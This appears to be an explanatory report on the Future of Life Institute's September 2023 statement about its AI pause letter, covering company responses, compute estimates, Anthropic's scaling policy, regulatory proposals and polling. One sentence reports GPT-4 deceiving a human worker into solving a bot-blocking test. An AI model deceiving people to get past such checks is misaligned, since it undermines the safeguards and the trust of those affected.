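# The Future of Life Institute's September 2023 statement on its AI pause letter, six months on

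## The March 2023 letter and the six months that followed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest language model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Tens of thousands of people signed the pause letter, but no laboratory agreed to pause. In the September statement, issued on 21 September 2023 as the six months were about to end, FLI reviewed what had changed, put questions to AI companies and called for binding regulation.

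FLI was founded in 2014. Its founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several other non-profits.

### Terms of the letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Research on existing systems could continue, with more of it going into making those systems accurate, interpretable and safe. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all key actors. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly.

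Under the letter's proposal, laboratories and independent experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". This is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and it is very demanding for systems that, according to the signatories, not even their creators could understand or reliably control.

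The signatories also wanted developers to help policymakers build up the governance of AI much faster. Their minimum list had seven items:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and provenance systems, to distinguish real from synthetic content and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm caused by AI
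- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

Tracking of computing power and outside audits return among the demands of the September statement.

Nine days later, FLI explained its reasoning in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The request concerned the very few developers able to train models beyond GPT-4. FLI believed that these companies would like to slow down but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. It thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It cited as a precedent the biologists who halted recombinant DNA experiments before the 1975 Asilomar conference set rules for them. FLI conceded that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped that the call for a pause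 would build the political will for them.

Kahn noticed on the day of his report that the letter did not define a model's "power" or give a method for verifying a pause. In its answers, FLI proposed the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for power and suggested that a pause could apply above some threshold, but it named no figure. On verification, it offered only the letter's general call to track large pools of computing power.

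Kahn counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and TechTarget put the number at about 2,000 later that week. These early counts are unreliable because the letter leaked before its planned release and some people maliciously added the names of others who had not signed. FLI had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), the September statement, gave the total as more than 30,000, so nearly all the growth came in the first six weeks. The prominent signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the head of the image-generation company Stability AI and a few research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

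### April to September 2023

Policymakers were slow to respond at first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the first substantive response at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 13 April. Asked about the letter, he said the company was not then training GPT-5, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023).

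On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. Six days later, at its annual developer conference, Google (2023) said that its next large model, Gemini, was "still in training", without mentioning a pause.

A US Senate Judiciary subcommittee discussed the letter on 16 May. The witnesses were Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had signed it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman told the senators that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. But he rejected a pause of fixed length and preferred audits and safety standards that a model must pass before training. He also favoured licences for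 the most powerful systems. He thought computing power would be the easiest criterion for deciding which systems needed a licence, but that dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents, would be more accurate. Marcus endorsed the letter in spirit but no longer insisted on the pause it called for. He preferred to stop companies from releasing systems to something like 100 million people without outside review.

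On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. The statement did not commit its signatories to any particular action, which may explain why people who had not signed the pause letter were willing to sign this one.

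On 7 June the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the United Kingdom would host a summit on AI safety in the autumn. The government later set it for 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. On 14 June the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act, the European Union's draft law on AI, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. The vote opened negotiations with the member states over the final text. The Parliament wanted to add duties for developers of general-purpose models.

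July was the busiest month for the companies. Anthropic released Claude 2, a rival to ChatGPT, on 11 July. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, the next day, less than four months after signing the letter against the race to build larger models. On 18 July Meta, the owner of Facebook, released Llama 2, a family of models that anyone could download.

China issued interim rules on generative AI on 13 July, and they took effect on 15 August. The rules apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China, and some of those companies must pass a security assessment. They do not cover research and development that does not reach the public, so they do not restrict training as such.

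In the United States, the administration relied on voluntary safety commitments from companies, which had no legal force. On 21 July Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised, among other things, to test their models internally and externally before release, share information about risks and develop watermarks for AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined on 12 September. The promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than any already on the market, including GPT-4. This threshold was close to FLI's, but the companies promised to test models above it and remained free to train them. The Senate held further hearings in the same months, including one on 25 July at which Bengio and Russell testified.

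### Did anyone train a larger model?

Whether a company trained past GPT-4 between 22 March and 22 September depends on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Researchers count these calculations in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, and use the total as a rough measure of a model's power. Training compute is also one way to define frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of a given time. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

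Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the research institute's database of AI models, gives two main ways to work it out. The first is to multiply the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the chips achieve, typically 30 to 50% in large runs. The second, for language models of the usual design, is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from) and by six. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens, so the second method gives about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. When neither method works, Epoch infers compute from a model's scores on standard tests.

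The table compares GPT-4 with models released during the six months or soon after. Epoch AI supplies the figures for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) gives the figure for Falcon-180B, a model from the United Arab Emirates.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (10²⁵ operations) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
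| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | Meta | July 2023 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 0.38 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | November 2023 | 2.2 | 1.05 |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection | November 2023 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 | 2.4 |

By this measure, Llama 2, Falcon-180B and Inflection-2 would have been allowed under the pause. The gap between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4 is far too small to be meaningful. That leaves Gemini Ultra, the largest of Google's three Gemini models.

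Gemini Ultra's training run almost certainly overlapped with the six months, although Google has published no training dates and its remark of 10 May did not specify which size was in training. Where dates are missing, Cottier and colleagues assume 60 days between the end of training and publication. Google presented Gemini on 6 December, so on that assumption training ended around 7 October, fifteen days after FLI's period closed. To fit the whole run into those fifteen days, Google would have needed some 350,000 of the chips it used, at 40% of their peak speed. *Gemini* (2023), the model's technical report, describes a large fleet spread over several data centres without giving a number, and public accounts put it well below 100,000. GPT-4 came out seven months after it finished training in August 2022. The same delay for Gemini Ultra would put the end of its training in early May 2023,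 still inside the six months.

Its size is much less certain. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's compute, and Epoch's figure rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Epoch labels its estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra "low-precision". In its guide, it cites GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, for which the true value should lie within a factor of 31 nine times in ten. The other grades in the guide allow a factor of 10 or 3. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the chance that Gemini Ultra used more compute than GPT-4 is about 62% with a factor of 31, 67% with a factor of 10 and 82% with a factor of 3.

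Other evidence raises the odds. On 28 August 2023, during the six months, *Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023), an analysis in a chip-industry newsletter, predicted that Google would exceed GPT-4's compute fivefold before the end of the year, and said that it had already begun training Gemini's successor. Epoch's later figure is only half as high, but both estimates put Google above GPT-4. Gemini Ultra's record scores on 30 of the 32 tests that Google reported add little, since Epoch had already used test scores in its estimate and better methods can raise scores without more compute. The cost estimates, $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra, seem to suggest that Gemini Ultra used less compute, but Google designs its own chips and gets them for less than its rivals pay for theirs. Google was probably training a model with more compute than GPT-4 during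 the six months, though nobody outside Google and OpenAI can be sure.

The same secrecy would have hampered the pause. Without GPT-4's figure, a rival that wanted to comply could not have known what the limit was, and an inspector could not have checked whether it had complied.

OpenAI's position is less clear. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reports that Altman repeated in June that the company was far from ready to train GPT-5. If he was right, OpenAI held off training its next flagship model for most of the six months, even though it rejected the request to pause. But his assurances were about a model called GPT-5, and the letter covered any model more powerful than GPT-4.

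Companies may also have trained models that they never announced, and Rahman and colleagues warn that they cannot count these. The first publicly known model that Epoch AI places above 10²⁶ operations, about five times GPT-4's total, is Grok-3, which Musk's xAI released in February 2025.

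## What the September statement said and asked for

FLI opened its September statement by saying that governments had started to act but companies had not slowed down. It pointed to the European Parliament's stricter draft of the AI Act, the hearings in Congress, the meetings at the White House and polls in which Americans preferred a slower pace. In its September newsletter, *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, FLI wrote that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified.

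Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and FLI's executive director, complained that the companies acknowledged they might have to pause but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how such a slowdown might occur".

### Anthropic's condition for pausing

Two days before the statement, on 19 September, version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. In it, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay releases whenever it became able to build stronger models before it could meet the safety rules for them.

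Anthropic's policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 1 covers harmless systems such as a chess program. Level 2 covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities, and Anthropic placed Claude 2 there. A model reaches Level 3 if it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeds at half of a set of tasks that test whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

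Anthropic promised to test its models every three months, and also each time their effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better training methods. The company aimed to set the tests to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the danger point, so a fourfold jump between tests should not carry it past that point.

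If a model triggered the warning and Anthropic did not yet have the security measures for the next level, it would stop training and investigate. There were three possible outcomes:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write new tests, update the policy and continue.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until the measures were in place.
- If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down its weights, the learned values that a thief would need to run it, and consider deleting them.

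Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. In its announcement, it argued that the rule would give it a reason to solve safety problems, because solving them would allow it to resume training.

Aguirre's charge was therefore wrong about Anthropic. It was fair to the others at the time, since Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's review for the Centre for the Governance of AI. But Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results itself, and it had not yet defined Level 4. It also reserved the right to loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

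### The seven questions

With the statement FLI released *AI Answers Now* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), a short paper of questions for AI companies. It urged policymakers, journalists and the public to put them to the companies too. In shortened form they are:

1. Could the systems you are building destroy civilisation or permanently disempower humanity?
2. Do you fully understand how your systems work and make decisions?
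3. What would make you pause, and how would you do it?
4. Could people use your systems to kill or hurt others, and how will you prevent this?
5. Are you responsible, and legally liable, for the harm your products cause?
6. Could humanity lose control of advanced AI, and what is your plan for preventing it?
7. How is such powerful AI compatible with democracy?

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had in effect answered the first question in May, when they signed the statement on the risk of extinction, which FLI quoted in the same paper. The fourth question has less support than its wording suggests. FLI wrote that "AI labs" had admitted that AI could significantly help bioterrorists within two to three years, but the only support it quoted was Dario Amodei's July testimony to the Senate. Amodei spoke for one company, Anthropic, and described a substantial risk if developers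 did not put suitable safeguards in place.

The third question is the most useful, because a company can answer it only with a plan. FLI asked under what circumstances a company would pause, how it would carry out the slowdown, and how outsiders could be sure it would not move the threshold as its models came close. The last point is the hardest, because the company that sets the threshold is also the one that loses money and ground to rivals when its models reach it.

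Anthropic's policy covered the circumstances and the procedure in some detail, but it offered mostly internal checks against a moving threshold. The board had to approve any change after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic had to publish the change before it took effect, and a designated officer had to report to both bodies every quarter. The policy also allowed Anthropic to replace a test it found too cautious. That is reasonable, since early tests of dangerous abilities were bound to be crude, but an outsider would have had trouble telling such a correction from a moved threshold. FLI's worry was well founded. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic widened the emergency exception in the second version of the policy and dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026.

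### The demands on governments

FLI named three policies in the statement: compute registration, a rigorous process for auditing powerful systems, and licences for their deployment. Most of the details are in *Policymaking in the Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), dated 12 April, which FLI wrote for governments to use whether or not the laboratories paused.

Compute registration relies on chips being easier for governments to monitor than data, algorithms or talent. A model like GPT-4 needs thousands of specialised chips running for months, and few companies make them. Tegmark, FLI's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that the data centres are large enough to detect from space, and compared control of the chips to control of plutonium and enriched uranium. Under the April plan, chip suppliers and cloud companies would have to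 check the identity of large customers, and governments would monitor how data centres used their computing power. A developer would get access to a large amount of it only after a full risk assessment. Software built into the chips would alert regulators to an unauthorised training run. American export rules already required licences to send many such components to certain countries, but they gave the government no information about large clusters at home, and some foreign companies avoided them by renting computing power from cloud providers.

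Aguirre went further in *Six months later, our call to slow AI development is more crucial than ever*, an article he wrote for The Hill. He wanted a federal agency to keep a detailed registry of "giant AI experiments", so that the government would know about training runs as well as hardware. The agency would also work with manufacturers to build safety and verification features into their chips.

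FLI modelled its proposal for independent audits on the "conformity assessments" in the EU's draft AI Act, which would require high-risk systems to meet set standards before going on the market. Accredited outside auditors would examine models that were general-purpose, trained with a lot of compute or likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. They would test for dangers such as unethical behaviour and potential use as a weapon. To get a certificate, the developer would have to show that it had reduced the risks and disclose those that remained. The United States had only a voluntary framework for assessing AI risk, and FLI objected that this framework let organisations simply "accept" risks that fell on everyone else.

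Licensing would shift the burden of proof from the regulator, who ordinarily must show that a product is dangerous in order to stop it, to the developer, who would have to show that it is safe. FLI had explained this most clearly on 30 May in *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), which drew on how the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Auditors would examine a developer's safety and security procedures before a large training run. Before releasing a system above a set level of capability, the developer would have to provide evidence that it posed no undue risk and that its benefits outweighed its harms. Monitoring would continue after release, as it does for drugs.

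In the September statement, FLI mentioned licences only for deployment. This is narrower than the pause letter, which was about training, and it leaves a gap, as Albergotti pointed out to Tegmark, because somebody has already built a system by the time it can be tested. Tegmark replied that governments also regulate research on dangerous viruses, long before there is any product. FLI's May paper and its plan for the British summit do cover training runs, so FLI wanted more than the statement asked for.

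FLI set no size threshold for training runs in September. It gave figures on 30 October in *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), which adapts Anthropic's levels and turns them into legal duties. A system falls into a level if it meets either the compute or the capability criterion in the policy's table.

| Level | Compute (operations) | Capability | Before training | Before deployment |
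|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None set | No meaningful catastrophic risk | No duty | No duty |
| 2 | None set | Early signs of dangerous abilities | Register with the national authority | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 3 | 10²⁶ | Large increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or some ability to act alone | National authority approves a safety plan | National authorities approve a numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
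| 4 | 10²⁷ | Could lead to AI that matches human experts at all economically valuable mental work | International agency approves a safety plan | International agency certifies a formal proof that the model meets safety requirements |

The compute threshold for Level 3 is about five times the estimate for GPT-4. A company could have trained a model somewhat larger than GPT-4, which the pause letter would have forbidden, and stayed below Level 3 unless the model's abilities put it there. FLI marked its own policy as having no compute limit in its comparison of proposals. Developers could train models of any size if the authorities approved.

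That approval may have been impossible to obtain. Anthropic wrote in its policy that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today". A licensing authority would then have had to either refuse the most powerful systems, at least until research could provide such evidence, or accept weaker evidence.

Liability is not among the statement's three demands, but it appears in the fifth question, in the April paper and in Aguirre's article. FLI wanted strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems and of systems for critical functions, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. If a developer had authorised another company's use of its system, a victim could claim the full damages from either. Albergotti asked Tegmark whether a lawsuit would come too late. Tegmark agreed that it would in the case of human extinction, but he expected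 many smaller disasters first and thought paying for those would make companies more careful.

The last demand was for a power to halt development. "The steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now," Aguirre said in the statement, and in The Hill he wrote that the US government should at minimum be able to trigger a pause. This would require the legal authority to order a stop and the technical means to find the training run and check that it has ended. The registry and the chip features would provide much of the technical means. Aguirre did not say which official could order a stop or on what evidence. In October FLI added that systems above Level 3 should have a kill-switch that nobody could remove, so that the authorities could shut down a model and all its copies.

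### The plan for the British summit

On 10 September FLI had published *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023), with a draft declaration for governments to sign at Bletchley Park. The signatories would recognise that advanced AI could have catastrophic consequences, that governments had to take the lead in preventing them and that no country could contain the risks alone. They would meet every six months, spend more on safety research and adopt national strategies that included compulsory independent audits, monitoring of large concentrations of computing power and better security at AI companies.

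The statement called for a working group to design a new global agency that would coordinate the governance of advanced AI, advise on safety standards and make sure countries followed them. FLI wanted the design ready for discussion at the next summit, which it proposed for May 2024, with Britain as temporary secretariat. It also asked national governments to create licensing systems for large training runs.

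The declaration would also restrict the open-source release of models whose capabilities passed set thresholds. In an open-source release, a developer lets anyone download the model, much as Meta had done with Llama 2 in July. FLI reasoned that training a powerful model takes a lot of computing power but adapting it afterwards may not, so someone with consumer hardware might be able to adapt a downloaded model for cyberattacks or designing pathogens.

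Tegmark insisted in the statement that there should be no "second-tier" participants at the summit. FLI wanted Brazil, China, the EU, India, Japan and the United States to attend, and urged Washington and Beijing to talk about AI despite their rivalry. It advised the British government to look beyond the American voluntary commitments and to ask companies for their safety plans in advance, so that other governments could examine them.

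### From a six-month stop to permanent rules

Aguirre now spoke of the British process as the best bet for "slowing down" AI development, which Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) called a subtle reframing of the original goal. Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make it respectable to ask for one. In March FLI had also counted on a joint commitment by the companies, but by September it was relying only on political will for regulation.

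The new approach would still stop some training. Tegmark thought that if politicians listened to voters, "there will be safety standards. And they will cause there to be a pause." A company that could not meet the standards would have to wait until it could, as a drug company waits for the results of its trials. The length of the delay would depend on the evidence, so companies would have a reason to spend money on safety to shorten it.

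This only works if the standards are strict enough that companies cannot meet them immediately. It also takes longer than a voluntary pause, which the companies could have begun the day after the letter, because a licensing system needs a law, an agency and staff who can judge the evidence. The plan would not restrain anyone until the rules were in force, and Tegmark himself complained that technology moved much faster than policymaking.

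FLI still supported a pause, and its position had changed more gradually than it looked. The March letter already contained a list of permanent rules, and in May FLI still wanted a halt to models far beyond the existing ones. In its October paper, FLI wrote "let's not pause AI" but also called for an immediate pause on every system that fell short of its proposed standards. The pause now had no fixed end date and applied to each system until it met those standards. Anthropic had reached a similar idea by another route, but FLI objected that Anthropic's policy let development continue as long as the company itself considered it safe.

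### The signatories' comments

FLI closed the statement with comments from eight of the letter's signatories, who disagreed on how much the six months had achieved. Bengio welcomed the "groundswell of alarm" and found governments very open to dialogue. Danielle Allen, a political scientist at Harvard, was relieved to see public leaders speed up their work. Russell compared the earlier response to AI to an out-of-office reply to an email from aliens announcing their arrival. After the letter, he wrote, humanity had come back to the office and read the email. Rachel Bronson, who ran the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was heartened that governments were starting to listen.

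Jaan Tallinn was struck mainly by how worried the public was. Steve Wozniak warned about bad actors and wanted a policy that held humans responsible for what AI does. The historian Yuval Noah Harari used the image of approaching aliens and feared that people could lose control of the planet within a few years. None of the three judged what governments had done so far.

Gary Marcus saw plenty of talk and many "photo opportunities", but "not enough action". He pointed to the lack of new laws and wrote that no major technology company had committed to openness about its training data. He disagreed with Bengio, Allen and Russell partly because he was judging results, while they were pleased that governments were paying attention. Bengio also said that governments still had to act swiftly.

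Marcus's remark about laws fits the United States Congress, which had held hearings, and the European Union, which was still negotiating the AI Act. But it leaves out China, where the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Chinese central government, 2023) had been in force for five weeks. Marcus was right in a narrow sense, because government agencies issued the measures rather than a legislature, but the measures bind companies. Services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, and the authorities can suspend a provider that refuses to correct a violation. Aguirre told Axios that China's approval process for chatbots proved that governments could slow releases.

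The Chinese rules do not cover unreleased models, so they do little about the danger that the pause letter described. Much of their content concerns the output of services, which must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and avoid banned material. In its October comparison, FLI credited China with registration and liability requirements, but not with independent audits or a duty on developers to prove safety. The rules go some way towards what Marcus wanted on training data. Providers must explain the sources of their data to inspectors who ask, though inspectors must keep any trade secrets confidential.

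## How the statement was received and how well its evidence holds

Much of the coverage at the six-month mark consisted of FLI's own people explaining their position. FLI's newsletter listed twelve articles, interviews and other appearances, all by its staff or founders. Journalists who gave their own opinion mostly judged the March letter and said little about the statement's three demands. One exception was Albergotti, who pressed Tegmark on licences, computing power and liability.

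Axios thought that FLI had failed to win a pause but might be succeeding in a longer effort to slow AI down, because the letter had helped make it normal to voice deep fears about the technology. Hurst (2023), in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*, called the letter "something of a milestone". In October, Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) said that the "so-called pause was more like a firing gun." Companies such as Meta and Amazon did move more of their resources into AI during those months, but the letter cannot have started the race, because FLI had already complained in it of an "out-of-control race".

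Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, told Axios that the people behind the letter had been "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Hoffman had a stake in this because Inflection was building large models itself. Developers kept talking about risk after the letter, as the extinction statement and the voluntary commitments show. But neither came from FLI, so Hoffman may still have been right about FLI's credibility.

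### Older objections to the letter

Other criticism dated from the spring, when Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that many experts had raised concerns about the campaign's supporters. Some critics accused the signatories of exaggerating what the language models of the day could do. Others thought that talk of future catastrophe distracted from harm that AI was already causing.

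Accused of hype, FLI replied that AI could already compete with humans at many tasks and that it knew of no natural law that would stop progress there. It admitted it might be wrong about how soon AI would match the best humans, but gave examples of danger that did not depend on the timing. In 2022 researchers had shown that a drug-discovery model could design biochemical weapons, and OpenAI had documented how GPT-4 could trick a human worker into solving a test meant to keep bots out.

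FLI said it took the present harms of discrimination, misinformation and job losses seriously and had supported rules against them. There is some evidence that the letter did not draw attention away from these issues. *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of 28 surveys by the research group AI Impacts, found that Americans still thought first of misinformation, automation and surveillance, and less of losing control of AI. But the review covers public opinion, and the critics may have been more worried about politicians' attention.

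The letter did not succeed by its own terms, because the pause it called for did not happen. Tegmark answered the charge of failure by saying he had never expected an immediate pause. This is hard to reconcile with the letter, in which FLI asked laboratories to "immediately pause", and with FLI's statement in March that a pause by the companies was its "central hope". Tegmark may well have been sincere, since a person can hope for something without expecting it. But he named the easier goal, a public debate, only after the harder one had failed.

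### Did the letter change politics?

In the statement, FLI said that the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". Hurst mentions two direct signs of the letter's influence: a US Senate hearing that cited it and a "formal reply from the European Parliament". FLI had already pointed to a call by UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation.

The Senate hearing is weak evidence of the letter's influence. Altman was the main witness on 16 May, and even without the letter, the senators had plenty of reason to question the head of the company behind ChatGPT.

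Members of the European Parliament (2023) signed the European reply in April as individuals, not on behalf of the Parliament. They promised to write rules into the AI Act for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, and asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to convene a global summit. According to Business Recorder's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI systems*, they rejected FLI's "more alarmist statements" but agreed with its core message. Fox News reported that one of them, Dragoș Tudorache, called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist". Despite these criticisms, the reply is the best evidence for FLI's claim, because the signatories answered the letter directly and the Parliament voted for obligations on general-purpose models two months later.

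The members gave another reason for acting, however. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast, call for global oversight* quotes them as saying that the arrival of powerful AI and the public's access to it had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work". The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, told Hurst that FLI had argued since then that the law should cover models such as GPT-3. The dispute over general-purpose models was therefore about two years old when the letter came out.

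The letter prompted the timing of UNESCO's call, but UNESCO used the occasion to promote a different remedy. CGTN (2023) reported on 31 March that UNESCO had asked governments to apply its recommendation on the ethics of AI, which its member states had endorsed in November 2021. *UN agency calls on governments to implement global ethical framework for AI* (Musto, 2023) reports that UNESCO said this recommendation provided all the necessary safeguards. FLI was asking for new ones.

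ChatGPT probably did more than the letter to put AI on the political agenda. It had more than 100 million users by January 2023 (Murray, 2023), and in February a Microsoft chatbot made news by telling a journalist to leave his wife. GPT-4 followed in March, shortly before the letter. Public worry was also high before the letter. *AI Answers Now*, FLI's companion paper to the statement, cites a January Monmouth University poll in which 55% of Americans worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence and 55% wanted a federal agency to regulate it.

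The letter gave politicians and journalists a concrete proposal to react to, and it probably made some responses come sooner. Nobody can say how much of the year's legislation and diplomacy would have happened without it, but most of the causes predated it.

### Do Americans want a slowdown?

FLI's main evidence on this point is a poll that the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) published as *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. AIPI was a new think tank that wanted to "gauge and shape public opinion" and to press lawmakers to act. YouGov conducted the poll online from 18 to 21 July 2023, questioning 1,001 voters, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. AIPI reported that 72% preferred to slow down AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up.

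Those two numbers may belong to different questions. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list the group updated until January 2024, gives the wording. On one question, 82% wanted to "go slowly and deliberately" and 8% to speed up, after reading brief arguments. On another, 72% wanted to slow down development and deployment and 12% wanted to speed them up. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* also gave the result as 82% to 8%. AIPI seems to have been careless with its figures, since the same press release gives the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in one place and 86% in another. In all of these versions, though, a very large majority wanted to go slower.

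Support for a pause is lower and depends more on how the question is asked. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults on 3 April whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Respondents first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for one because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity". In response, 41% were strongly in favour, 28% somewhat in favour, 9% somewhat against, 4% strongly against and 18% unsure.

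In its companion paper, FLI reported the poll result as 69% in support and 4% strongly opposed. It counted everyone who supported the proposal, strongly or not, but only those who strongly opposed it, which left out more than two-thirds of the opponents. FLI also linked to the wrong YouGov question, which was about whether people feared that AI would end the human race.

YouGov then tested whether mentioning the letter had swayed people. From 7 to 11 April, it randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to one of three versions of the question. Support was 57% for a plain version without arguments, 61% for the original and 60% for a version that added the critics' case. Only about 330 people saw each version, so a four-point difference could be due to chance. Mentioning the letter therefore probably explains little of the 69%. The drop from 69% to 61% on identical wording suggests that support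 was at a high point soon after the letter made the news, although YouGov had also changed the earlier questions and the population it sampled.

The table shows these results alongside later ones from AI Impacts' list, including a poll by Rethink Priorities, a research group that AI Impacts says may have its own agenda.

| Poll (2023) | Sample | Proposal | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
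| YouGov, 3 April | 20,810 adults | Six-month pause on some AI development | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | 1,000 adult citizens | The same, in three wordings | 57–61% | 19–22% |
| Rethink Priorities, 14 April | 2,444 people | Pause on AI research, after arguments for and against | 51% | 25% |
| YouGov, 5 June | 2,000 people | Six-month pause on some AI development | 56% | 20% |
| AIPI, 18–21 July | 1,001 voters | Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

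AI Impacts also lists a YouGov poll in which 80% favoured a six-month pause. The answers to that question add up to 99%, so people probably had no "not sure" option, and the figure is not comparable with the others.

The last row matters most for FLI, which wanted governments to be able to order a stop. Supporters outnumbered opponents by two to one but fell just short of a majority. Tegmark told Albergotti that two-thirds of Americans in a recent poll wanted "some kind of pause", a larger share than most of these surveys found. The July poll is more favourable to the statement's demands. After reading brief arguments, voters supported a combination of licences, safety evaluations and independent audits for advanced models by 64% to 13%, and regulation of the supply of specialised chips by 56% to 18%.

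Aguirre said in the statement that 80% of Americans did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. FLI's companion paper gives the figure AIPI found, 82%, so Aguirre was probably rounding. AIPI had asked voters, not all Americans, whether they agreed that executives "can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry". People tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them, which may have raised the number. But Ipsos, another polling company, got a similar result in June with a different question, finding that 83% did not trust the developers of AI to act responsibly.

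In the same Ipsos survey, 72% did not trust the federal government to regulate AI either. FLI left this out, although it bears directly on the proposal for a federal agency. Aguirre also said a "bipartisan majority" supported such an agency. AIPI found that 56% of all voters were in favour and 14% against, and that Republicans were in favour by two to one. If enough Republicans were undecided, fewer than half of them would have been in favour.

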